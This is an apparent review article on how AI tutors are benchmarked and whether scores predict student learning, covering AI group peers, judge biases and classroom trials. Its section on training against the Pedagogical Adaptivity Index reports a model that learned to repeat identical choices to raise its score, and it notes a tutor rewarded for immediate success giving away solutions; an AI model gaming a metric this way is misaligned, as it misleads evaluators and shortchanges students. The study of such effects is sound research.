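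This design makes silence a decision that researchers can record and study. The example activity teaches Python beginners regular expressions, a notation for finding patterns in text. The paper describes the software but reports no results on learning.

### Students and teachers with AI peers

*Designing AI Peers for Collaborative Mathematical Problem Solving with Middle School Students* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day summer camp where 24 pupils solved maths problems in human groups and with two AI peers, one better at maths than the other. The system followed the stages of PISA's framework. With the AI peers, pupils felt less time pressure (5.67 compared with 9.62 on a 20-point scale), but they felt less socially attached to the group and thought it was less well coordinated.

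The comparison is loose because the human-only sessions came first and the AI sessions involved typing into a chat window. The typing probably explains why pupils rated the AI sessions as more physically demanding. The researchers also tested at least eight measures, and only the drop in time pressure (p = 0.002) would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

The pupils' comments are more informative than the ratings. Many felt that the AI peers were doing the work for them. If a pupil didn't answer within a set time, an AI peer took the turn to keep the conversation going, and one pupil complained, "Sometimes I want to think about it more." Pupils also said that a pause seemed respectful if the AI had been listening, but looked like a breakdown if it had dominated the discussion. A judge would need to see the earlier turns to tell the two kinds of pause apart.

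Teachers had similar complaints about Phoenix, a voice agent that Ravi, Stevens and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exploring Teachers' Perspectives on Using Conversational AI Agents for Group Collaboration*. Thirty-three teachers worked with it in groups of three on tasks such as ranking the items to save from a sinking ship. A second model read the last eight lines of conversation and let Phoenix speak only if someone seemed to be addressing it. Phoenix still interrupted, and one teacher compared it to a smoke alarm with a low battery. Another said it responded to stupid arguments the same way it responded to good ones.

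Some groups asked Phoenix to settle their disagreements. That might save time in a lifeboat, but if Phoenix told Maya and Ben who was right, it would end the argument they could have learned from.

Small details of an agent may change how a group treats it, though the evidence is weak. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026), the same team reports that teachers treated Phoenix more as a tool when it had a British accent and more as a peer when it had an Indian or African American one. Survey ratings didn't differ significantly between accents, and each accent had a different human moderator, which could explain the difference in how teachers treated Phoenix.

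Two other studies are even smaller. *CollaClassroom* (Sayeed, Saiem and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 Bangladeshi university students both a private and a shared AI chat. Students who thought the AI supported equal participation also tended to think it contributed meaningfully (a correlation of 0.86), but both are opinions from the same survey, so they are weak evidence of who actually took part. In *Exploring AI Peer in Collaborative Mathematics Learning* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers pretended to be students, one at a time. The study found that the AI stopped seeming like a peer when it agreed blindly or taught too much.

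None of these studies of AI peers tested what anyone had learned.

### What exists and what doesn't

As of December 2026, no public benchmark appears to score language models on how well they help a group of people learn. The closest work is about AI facilitators for adult discussions.

Tsirmpas and colleagues combined nine collections of conversations into a dataset called PEFKI, which they offer as a benchmark for when facilitators intervene. The conversations come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and formal debates, and none come from classrooms. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) has an AI evaluator read a three-person discussion and predict, from 0 to 100, how helpful it would be to summarise, to prompt quiet members or to challenge the consensus. Maya's group might need a challenge once everyone has settled on 5/6. But the score is a prediction, so a high one doesn't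 show that the challenge would help.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a full test. Each group had three people and an AI facilitator that decided after each message whether to speak. The groups discussed a policy, negotiated over money and tried to agree on a charity. The researchers first recorded 432 conversations, using facilitator instructions written separately for each task. They then had a model study some of them and write one general set of rules.

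An AI judge compared what the two facilitators would do at 736 moments in recordings the model hadn't studied. The original facilitator had spoken at half of these moments. The judge preferred the facilitator using the general rules in 61.4% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. That figure was 66.9% where the original facilitator had spoken, which implies about 56% where it had stayed silent. The judge agreed fairly well with human raters (a kappa of 0.70).

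The new facilitator then led 462 live conversations, taking 24.7% fewer turns than the original. Participants reported less friction and felt more comfortable speaking, so an AI facilitator can apparently talk less without making the group worse off. But the researchers compared new groups with groups recorded earlier instead of assigning groups to facilitators at random, so other differences between the two sets may have contributed.

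The bigger limitation for education is that the study measured only how people felt, what they thought of the facilitator and whether they reached a deal. Maya's group could have scored well on these measures by agreeing on 5/6 quickly and pleasantly, even if Maya still couldn't add 1/4 and 2/3 the next day.

### Is group work too dependent on context to standardise?

One explanation for the gap is that group work can't be standardised. The same question could bring Sofia into the discussion one day and embarrass her another. A group's results also depend heavily on who is in it, and Shaw and Child describe how hard it is to separate one person's contribution from that effect. Even experts often disagree about when to step in, so Tsirmpas and colleagues ran their study as a survey rather than trying to establish right answers.

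This is a good argument against an answer key with one correct move for every moment, but a much weaker one against testing at all. One-to-one tutoring depends on context too, so TutorMoments had several teachers judge each moment. PISA showed that a test can hold the teammates constant, though this makes it somewhat less realistic. Liu and colleagues kept some of that realism by using two kinds of test. They compared facilitators at the same point in a recorded conversation, which kept the context identical, and used live groups to see how people respond.

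Live groups are expensive, though, partly because pupils in the same group influence each other and so provide less independent evidence. If $n$ pupils work in groups of $m$ and results within a group correlate at $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A study of 300 pupils in groups of three, with a within-group correlation of 0.3, would be about as precise as a study of 188 pupils working separately. Averaging out differences in group composition therefore requires testing many groups, and each new model would need a new set of groups.

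## Whether a high teaching score means that students learn more

Nearly all the benchmark scores so far measure what a tutor does, but schools care about what students can do afterwards. A high score predicts learning only if the judge prefers the replies that help, students act on those replies, and what they gain lasts until they have to work alone. Researchers know much more about how well judges recognize helpful replies than about whether students learn from them.

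### How AI judges go wrong

AI judges are known to be biased towards long replies, replies in a certain position and their own replies. These biases distort comparisons between tutors in different ways.

Suppose one tutor answers the pupil who wrote 2/5 by asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. Another tutor asks the same question but adds a definition of a denominator, some praise and an offer of more help. The additions give the pupil more to read but nothing more to think about, yet a judge with a length bias will give the longer reply a higher mark. This bias is especially harmful in tutoring because models already write two to four times as much per turn as human tutors do, and a developer who followed such a judge would make the replies even longer. One way to check for the bias is to pad some replies with empty sentences and see whether their marks go up.

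Position bias matters when a judge compares two replies side by side. If the judge picks the first reply 60% of the time when both are equally good, a tutor whose replies always appear first will seem better than an equally good tutor. Showing every pair in both orders brings the average back to 50%, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling good replies from bad ones. A judge that always picked the first reply would also put every tutor at 50%, however bad, so researchers should also report how often the judge picks the same reply in both orders.

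Self-preference is harder to detect, since a judge may favour its own replies because they are better. Using a second judge from another developer helps to separate the two explanations, and in SIT-Eval this roughly halved Claude's lead. Adak and colleagues warn of a more serious version, in which the same model or closely related models simulate the student, supply the training reward and mark the result. A tutor can then score well by suiting the way one family of models behaves.

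Even without these biases, an AI judge's scores can differ from teachers' scores. Adak and colleagues report that AI judges match human labels on some aspects of tutoring but not others. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) cites earlier work in which automated and expert judgements differed on tasks that required specialised expertise. Agreement was high in ELBench and weak in EduBench, so validating the judge in one benchmark doesn't show that the judge in another is reliable.

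### When the score becomes the target

Developers also use teaching scores to train tutors, which is riskier than using them to compare tutors. Training pushes a model towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the score's designers did not anticipate. This is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz studied the problem with their own metric, the Pedagogical Adaptivity Index. The tutor reads a short description of a learner and plans five learning activities. For each activity, it makes five decisions, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give, choosing from four options each time. The metric looks up how well each choice suits the learner in tables based on theories of learning, then averages the 25 results into a score between −1 and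 +1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged +0.29 on 2,000 invented learners. The researchers chose its 30 lowest-scoring plans to correct. Since they couldn't retrain Gemini, they trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices on 589 of the cases, including those 30. Thirty-one trained educators, all graduate students, then rated the original and corrected versions of the plans from 1 to 5, without knowing the scores or which plans had changed. As a control, they also rated eight high-scoring plans that stayed the same.

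| Plans | Metric | Educators' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring cases, Gemini's original plans | +0.05 | 4.46 |
| Same 30 cases, Qwen before training | +0.06 | Not rated |
| Same 30 cases, Qwen after training | +0.42 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged plans, first round | +0.59 | 4.39 |
| Same 8 plans, second round | +0.59 | 4.51 |

The educators rated the unchanged plans about the same as before, so they hadn't become stricter. The switch from Gemini to Qwen doesn't explain the rise in the metric, because the untrained Qwen scored about the same as Gemini. But nobody rated the untrained Qwen's plans, so the switch could explain some of the fall in the ratings.

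The metric rose for a reason that follows from its formula. If $o_{t,d}$ is the option chosen for decision $d$ in activity $t$, and $c$ is the description of the learner, the score is

$$\text{PAI} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} s_d(o_{t,d},\, c)$$

Here $s_d$ is the score from the tables. The description $c$ stays the same for all five activities, as if the learner had learned nothing along the way, so the best option for the first activity is also the best for the other four. Suppose that, for a pupil who is new to adding fractions, an explanation scores 0.3, practice scores 0.8 and applying the skill to a new problem scores 0.4. A plan with an explanation, three rounds of practice and a new problem averages 0.62. A plan with five rounds of practice scores higher, averaging 0.80, even though few teachers would choose it.

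The trained model learned to do this, repeating the same choices across all five activities in every case, including 200 it had never seen. It also gave all 200 of those learners the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice, so it had stopped adapting one of its five decisions. Its score for that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but its overall adaptivity score was still 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained model.

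It is less clear how much of the fall in ratings was due to repetition, because training had also replaced the tutor's explanations of its choices with stock phrases that hardly mentioned the learner. When educators described the weakest aspect of a trained plan, about a fifth to a quarter of their comments mentioned monotony. Educators who mentioned it gave an average rating of 2.2, while the others gave 3.2, still far below the original 4.46. Unless repetition bothered many educators who didn't mention it, the stock phrases probably caused much of the fall.

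Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can be valid and still be unsafe to train against. The formula gives strong reason to think this metric is unsafe to train against, but the metric's validity is also doubtful. Even before training, it had no detectable relationship with the educators' ratings (rank correlation −0.15). Ninety percent of those ratings were 4 or 5, which left little variation for any metric to predict. The stage of learning, one of the learner conditions behind the scores, was also nearly impossible to infer from the descriptions.

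The researchers tried to fix the metric by letting the imagined learner progress between activities. This cut the trained plans' advantage from 0.37 to 0.07, but the plans that the educators preferred still didn't score higher.

The researchers also trained versions of the model that kept some variety, each to improve just one of the five decisions. These versions achieved at most about a third of the gain. The researchers take this as evidence that high scores require repetition, but each version would be expected to achieve only about a fifth of the gain even if variety and high scores didn't conflict.

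Some teaching scores don't reward repetition. A score for a single reply can't, and a rule such as "ask what the student means when a reply is vague" applies only when the student has been vague. But these scores have other weaknesses that training can exploit. Adak and colleagues describe a study with simulated students in which rewarding a tutor for immediate success on problems made it give away more solutions.

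Optimising a tutor can also help real students. In a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues, which Adak and colleagues summarise, a system used students' interactions to choose the difficulty of their practice problems. Those students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who got a fixed sequence. The exam was separate from the signals the system used, so the result can't be explained by the system raising its own score without improving learning.

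### How many studies measure learning

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their survey by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies at this level | Studies at this level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or a single response works as intended | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 |
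| 3 | The tutor affects a later task or the interaction | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Real students' learning, measured directly | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer to new material, or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

Most benchmarks in this field, including MathTutorBench and the BEA 2025 Shared Task, are at level 2. None of the ten studies that measured human learning is a benchmark.

Of the 88 studies, 78 didn't measure human learning, but some had no reason to. For example, a paper that tests whether simulated students make realistic mistakes doesn't claim that anyone learned anything, so it doesn't need to give students an exam. A fairer comparison includes only the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy, of which ten (16%) measured human learning. Among the 34 that reported a later outcome for the learner or the task, the share was 29%, but only one study tested transfer or delayed retention.

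The levels describe the kind of evidence, not its quality or result, so a careless experiment with real students can rank above a careful study of tutors' replies. A study that measures learning can reach level 4 even if it finds no benefit. One such study tested Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system with two AI characters. Students found it more engaging than reading, but it had no significant advantage for short-term learning.

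The evidence from real students is growing quickly. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, counts 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in March. The review's collection is different from the 88 studies and includes studies of AI tools for teachers. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools.

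### Learning with help and learning without it

Some trials have found clear benefits. Adak and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025) in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class, where students work on problems instead of just listening. They also cite a study in which maths help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains equivalent to those from help written by human tutors. They conclude that AI tutors can teach, but that the benefit depends on how the teaching is structured, whether students engage, what the tutoring is compared with and when learning is measured.

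The timing of the test is particularly important. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), Stanford's earlier review, found that AI tools improved students' work while they had access to them, but that results were mixed once students had to work without AI. A 2024 study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School is a reason for caution about results measured while students have AI. High-school students who used generative AI to prepare for maths exams did worse on tests than those who didn't, according to Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024).

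Two trials by the British company Eedi and Google DeepMind show how much the choice of test matters. In both, human tutors supervised an AI that helped students with maths in a text chat.

In the 2025 trial of 165 students, those with the supervised AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor working alone. According to Eedi, the AI tutor's advantage over a standard hint was 10 percentage points, and the human tutor's was 4.5. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the registration of the later trial, reports that the supervisors approved 76% of the AI's messages without substantive edits. The 2025 trial therefore measured the AI and its supervisors together, and can't show how well the AI would have done alone.

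The 2026 trial was much larger, with 1,179 students in ten UK schools. Each student was randomly assigned to one of four kinds of help after a wrong answer:

- fixed explanations and practice in the app
- a chat with a human tutor
- a chat with the supervised AI tutor
- a chat with the supervised AI tutor, which also received a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits

Students answered 56–58% of similar follow-up questions correctly after tutoring of any kind, compared with 43% after the fixed material, according to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026). But after ten weeks, tutoring had not improved scores on Star Maths, a broad standardised test, any more than the fixed material had. Students with human tutors scored slightly lower than the other groups.

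These results are compatible. The follow-up question resembled the one the student had just got wrong, so it showed whether the tutor had fixed that mistake. Star Maths covers far more of the subject. Ten weekly sessions of 30 to 35 minutes add up to less than six hours, and the tutors stepped in only after wrong answers. The tutored students also covered less material in more depth, which The 74 gives as a likely reason for the lower scores with human tutors.

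The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only 916 students took Star Maths both before and after. In planning the trial, Eedi Labs assumed that the first test would explain half the variation in the second. If that held, and if dropout was even across the groups, the margin of error for AI tutoring against the fixed material is about 0.12 standard deviations either way, which is larger than the effects of many worthwhile school programmes.

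The summary of each student's history made little difference to the results. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, told The 74 that the summary was probably superfluous because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer. Both AI tutors could respond to the student's current mistake, so the result doesn't mean that adaptive feedback is useless. It does suggest that a tutor could score highly on a benchmark for using a detailed student profile that adds little to learning.

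Tutoring also seemed to raise girls' scores on Star Maths and may have lowered boys' scores. Differences between subgroups often disappear in later studies, so this one needs another test, which two larger trials may provide. Eedi began one in September 2026 with over 15,000 students. The AI talks to them directly, and humans step in only when a conversation goes wrong. The other trial, described in J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, will use Star Maths to measure the progress of about 5,900 students during the 2026–27 school year.

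### Comparisons with human teachers

Research from Cambridge is less favourable to AI than Eedi's trials are. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published in December 2026, reports that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. If so, the main problem was feedback rather than accuracy, and an exam benchmark would have missed it.

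A University of Cambridge experiment compared Khanmigo with teachers and with web search. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 中国科学报's *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to one of the three. The students worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds, and Khanmigo and the teachers gave hints instead of answers. The analysis included answers from 149 students.

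Students with a teacher solved the most problems. Those with Khanmigo, an AI tutor, reported more effort in the second round than the teacher group did. Afterwards, 5.8% of the teacher group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the Khanmigo group and 32% of the web-search group. These results come from the sessions, so they don't show which students could solve similar problems a week later.

Both sets of results could be right, because Eedi's human tutors and the Cambridge teachers worked under different conditions. Eedi's tutors used text chat, like the AI, and may have lost some of the advantages of talking to a pupil in person. The AI tutors also differed, and humans supervised the one at Eedi.

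### When students don't use the tutor

Students who ignore a good tutor won't learn from it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some groups of students used Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial maths sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that its developers had set up to coach students without giving them answers.

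The programme raised maths achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. An effect of 0.07 would move an average student from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year of active participation would produce a gain of 0.14, or about the 56th percentile. Eedi's trial could have missed gains this small, at least in the comparison with fixed material.

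Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, highlights the larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That figure is a reasonable estimate of how much the whole programme can help students who use it. But it is weak evidence of the AI tutor's effect, because the programme also gave students lessons and exercises. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

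How the students used Khanmigo helps explain why. Although 96% of them tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

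Students often never started a conversation with the tutor, so the problem goes beyond low uptake within conversations. Benchmarks can't detect this when every item begins with a student who has already asked for help. In the Tennessee schools, perfect replies from the tutor would have had no effect on most of the sessions in which the median student made a mistake.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two other studies in which how much students used the tool mattered. In one, about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona had access to Goblins, an AI tutor that works through problems by text, voice and a shared whiteboard. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the comparison wasn't randomised, so the frequent users may simply have been more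 motivated.

In the other study, which was randomised, 15 of 30 professors at the University of Maryland added an AI assistant to their courses, while the rest taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. Giving students access to AI can therefore do harm, even if they are free to ignore it.

SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* argues that how teachers or parents integrate an AI tutor affects its success as much as the quality of the software does. If so, even a perfect measure of a tutor's quality would only roughly predict how much students learn in a particular school.

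### Whether benchmark scores predict learning

The most direct test would be to score several models on a teaching benchmark, have each one teach a randomly chosen group of students, and see whether students taught by the higher-scoring models learned more. Adak and colleagues name no such study in their survey. The trials described here mostly compare one AI tutor with a human, other materials or ordinary lessons, so they can't show whether benchmark rankings match rankings by student learning.

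One reason may be the cost of a large enough study. Suppose the true effects of AI tutors have a standard deviation of 0.05, measured in standard deviations of students' test scores. That is a large spread, given that the whole programme in Tennessee had an effect of about 0.07. If each tutor taught 300 students, and a pre-test explained half the variation in their later scores, chance would add an error of about 0.04 to each tutor's measured effect. A true correlation of 0.5 between benchmark scores and learning would then appear as about 0.39 on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 50 tutors and 15,000 students.

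Measuring a quicker outcome, such as whether students get the next question right, would make the study much cheaper. When Khan Academy tests changes to Khanmigo, it already tracks both this outcome and how well students engage. Comparing the two across many changes could show whether engagement and correct answers rise together. But Eedi's trial found large gains on the next question and none on the broad test, so gains on the next question wouldn't be enough to show lasting learning.

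Some indirect evidence suggests that teaching benchmarks reward behaviour that helps students learn. Fesler and colleagues found that tools with teaching safeguards, such as giving step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers, showed more promise than general-purpose AI. MathTutorBench and TutorBench also penalise tutors for giving away answers too early. LearnLM, the model behind the tutor in Eedi's 2025 trial, was among the better models for scaffolding in MathTutorBench, although the trial used a different version and humans supervised it.

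In the Tennessee trial, students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it withheld answers, according to a news column about the draft paper by Oreopoulos and Low. A simulated student keeps replying for as long as the test requires, so a tutor can earn full marks for withholding the answer even if a real student would have closed the chat.

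## What a benchmark covering several scenarios would need

Most parts of a better benchmark already exist separately. TutorMoments takes its items from real lessons, SIT-Eval lets the conversation continue, and Eedi's trials test students afterwards. Combining them would be expensive, and some parts cost far more than others.

### A stated use and a claim

Designers should begin by saying who will use the score and what it should tell them. That claim should be specific enough for evidence to contradict it, such as "shows whether a chatbot can find out why a 10-year-old got a fraction sum wrong, and help accordingly". "Measures tutoring ability" is too vague to test in this way. A specific claim is easy to write, although a narrow one is harder to advertise.

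Many designers skip this step or do it badly. Bean and colleagues drew their 445 benchmarks from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts coded them using a common set of questions. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance) on the 46 papers that two of them coded. Most teaching benchmarks appeared after the period the review covers, so they may be better or worse.

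Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations. The table applies the checklist to one teaching item, in which a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the model tutors the pupil for up to six replies, and the pupil then tries 1/4 + 2/3 alone.

| Recommendation | What it means for this item |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Finding the cause of a mistake and fitting help to it, with a separate score for each |
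| Measure only that | Check first that the model can add fractions, and don't reward longer replies |
| Use representative items | Take mistakes from real pupils' work, and vary the wording |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Say if the sum comes from an existing benchmark, and compare results on the two |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep other sums hidden, because 2/5 is a textbook mistake that models have probably met |
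| Use statistics | Repeat the conversation, and report a margin of error over many such items |
| Analyse errors | Separate wrong diagnoses from right diagnoses followed by poor help |
| Justify validity | Explain why this mistake matters, and compare the scores with those on similar tests |

The checklist doesn't require the new sum at the end. It includes explaining why a task is relevant, but not providing evidence that scores predict anything outside the benchmark. A teaching benchmark could therefore satisfy the whole checklist without anyone knowing whether pupils learn from the tutors it ranks highest.

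Scores on a good test should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability and much less with scores on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this standard to 56 benchmarks. By this standard, the Pedagogy Benchmark's correlation of about 0.9 with a graduate science exam is a bad sign.

### Students who behave like students

Scenarios should come from real practice, because a language model asked to invent a classroom will produce a typical one. Google's LearnLM team drew the 49 scenarios in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* from teachers' input, talks with education partners and common uses that its product team had identified. Each scenario sets out a topic, a learning goal, a student persona, an opening message and a rough plan for the conversation. Ai2 went further and used moments from recorded lessons. Recordings contain mistakes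 nobody would think to invent, but researchers must get consent, remove personal details and pay teachers to find the useful moments.

The same question should also come from several learners, to test whether the help adapts to each one. Using three learners per question triples the number of items, and for many topics designers may have only teachers' opinions to judge which reply suits which learner.

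The benchmark would need conversations that continue after the first reply, because otherwise a tutor gets no benefit from asking what the pupil was thinking. Neagu and colleagues cite research in which language models were 16 times less likely than people to seek clarification. Longer conversations require a simulated student, which someone must check against real ones. Even a long session is short compared with a school year. A benchmark called EduClaw-Bench follows simulated learners for 30 days. Almost none of the setups it tested kept up strong tutoring for that long, according to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*.

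Some of the simulated students should be reluctant. They could demand the answer, ignore a question or close the chat, as students in Tennessee apparently did when Khanmigo withheld answers. Deciding when they give up is difficult. If they always leave after two replies without an answer, tutors that give answers away will win, and if they never leave, tutors that withhold answers will. Designers would need logs from real students to set the rule, and should check whether a different rule changes the ranking.

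### Groups and safety

Only a group task can test whom a tutor addresses and when it stays quiet. Such a task is hard to score because much of what happens in a group is missing from the transcript. Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to label what middle-school pupils said while working on maths together (*When Youth Enter The Chat*, 2026). The model recognised questions very well (F1 of 0.947) but did poorly on disagreement (0.473), which is one of the main things a facilitator has to notice.

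The pupils also disputed some labels. While working on a problem, an eighth-grader called Ximena said that maths made her angry, and the model labelled this off-task. She objected that she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way". A facilitator that followed the label might have told her to get back to work. Only four pupils took part in these checks, so the checks can't show how often such mistakes happen, but asking pupils about a sample of labels would be easy to add to any group benchmark.

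The benchmark would need a separate safety score, because a high average can hide rare but serious mistakes. Edgell and colleagues tested nine models on L2-Bench, and all nine broke some of the rules that apply to every task, such as those on cultural sensitivity and data privacy.

Finding rare mistakes also takes a lot of testing. If a model makes no serious mistake in $n$ independent conversations, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). Sixty conversations without a serious mistake can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 5%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such conversations, so a benchmark needs far more items for safety than for the other scenarios.

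### Scoring that several teachers have checked

One expert's rubric may reflect that expert's habits, so several teachers should check both the criteria and the marks. L2-Bench is the best example of this. After a pilot, Edgell and colleagues asked teachers, assessment specialists, content developers, academics and learners to rate its tasks and criteria. They excluded 20 raters who seemed to be cheating or giving the same rating every time. The remaining 221 gave 1,447 ratings on 474 items, about three per item. All 12 competencies met the targets of 4.0 out of 5 for authentic tasks and 3.5 for adequate criteria.

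The ratings are good evidence that the tasks resemble real work, but weaker evidence for the taxonomy of competencies. People rating the tasks may not notice if the twelve competencies leave one out. The ratings also covered slightly less than half of the 1,000 tasks.

The practitioners agreed much less about whether an answer met a criterion. Their raw agreement was 89.8%, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.362. Both figures are possible if about 91% of the verdicts were the same, say "pass", because two people who each passed 91% of answers at random would agree 84% of the time.

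Edgell and colleagues argue that such disagreement partly reflects real differences in how teachers judge, and found that some raters of tasks and criteria were consistently stricter than others. They recommend looking at results for whole competencies instead of single items. This is sensible, but it limits how finely the benchmark can distinguish between models.

Edgell and colleagues' AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched the practitioners' majority verdict on 92.3% of 326 criteria. In its scoring, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.4 by 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.7 for each. They point out that those margins cover only the choice of tasks, not the raters' disagreement or the judge's mistakes. The judge and the higher-scoring model also come from the same developer, so a lead of 1.4 points is too small to rely on.

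### Hidden items and separate results

Designers need to keep some items hidden and replace them regularly. Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the originals were in the models' training data.

Developers increasingly have reason to tune their tutors to teaching benchmarks. Edtech Insiders quotes Jennifer Carolan, an investor who teaches a course at Stanford, as saying that a student team got its tutor onto TutorBench's leaderboard in a few weeks. This may show how fast tutors are improving, as Carolan believes, but a team that can see a benchmark's items could get a similar result by tuning its tutor to them.

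If test items are hidden, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. New items are never exactly as hard as the ones they replace, so some old items must stay in the test to make scores comparable from year to year.

A benchmark covering several scenarios should report results separately for each one, as Jiang and colleagues do with ELBench's modules. Publishing separate scores takes no extra work, but making each score precise takes a lot.

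### A blueprint with 360 starting points

Suppose a benchmark has six scenarios. The table shows what each might look like in maths.

| Scenario | What happens | Main thing to score |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake | A pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 | Whether the help fits the cause |
| Practising | The pupil works through five similar sums | Whether the help fades and the pupil can do the last sum alone |
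| Demanding the answer | The pupil wants the answer and may leave | Whether the pupil stays and does some of the thinking |
| Revising written work | The pupil explains the method in writing | Whether the next draft is better |
| Group work | Three pupils disagree about the answer | Whether each can do a new sum afterwards |
| Safety | The pupil mentions being hurt at home | Whether the tutor responds safely and directs the pupil to an adult |

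Each scenario has three learner states. One pupil has a misconception, such as a false rule for adding fractions. Another has never learned about common denominators and is guessing, and the third knows the method but was careless. All three can write the same wrong answer, 2/5. The first needs a reason to doubt the rule, the second needs teaching, and the third may only need to hear "check that again".

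With four subjects (say maths, science, programming and history) and five items for every combination, the benchmark has 6 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 360 starting points. If each question appears once with each of the three kinds of learner, writers need to produce only 120 questions.

For a pass-or-fail score, the 95% margin of error is

$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of items the model passes and $n$ is the number of items. The margin is widest when $p$ is 0.5. Each scenario has 60 starting points, which gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way, so a model that passes half of them could have a true rate anywhere from 37% to 63%. For a single learner state within a scenario, there are only 20 starting points and the margin is 22 points.

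A margin of error of 5 percentage points would require about 384 starting points per scenario, or 2,304 in all. Each combination would then need 32 items instead of 5.

The calculation understates the margin of error because a model that handles a question well with one learner will often handle it well with another. If results for the same question correlate at 0.3, the 60 starting points provide only as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the margin grows to 16 points. Comparing two models is easier because both face the same starting points. If their results differ on 12 of the 60, the margin on the gap between their scores is about 11 points, compared with 18 if each model had its own set.

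The smaller version could therefore show that a model is bad at group work, but it couldn't rank the top five models. That is still useful, because some weaknesses are large. For example, GPT-5.5 rarely challenged pupils in TutorMoments when given the plain prompt.

Teachers' time would be the main expense. If three teachers each spent ten minutes on every conversation, marking one model's conversations would take 180 hours with 360 starting points and 1,152 hours with 2,304. An AI judge would have to do most of the marking, with teachers checking a sample from every scenario. Checking only the easy scenarios could miss tasks where the judge is less reliable, since the judge's reliability in EduBench varied from task to task.

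### Checking scores against learning

A benchmark meant to identify good tutors should come with evidence that students learn more from the tutors it ranks highly. This is by far the most demanding requirement, since a direct test might take about 50 tutors and 15,000 students. An easier start would be to run the benchmark on tools that already have trial results.

More such results are coming. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) says that the organisation commissioned independent evaluations of AI tools in real classrooms during the 2025–26 school year and will publish a summary of every one, including the disappointing ones. Those are needed because checking a benchmark only against successful tools can't show that it would have flagged the failures.

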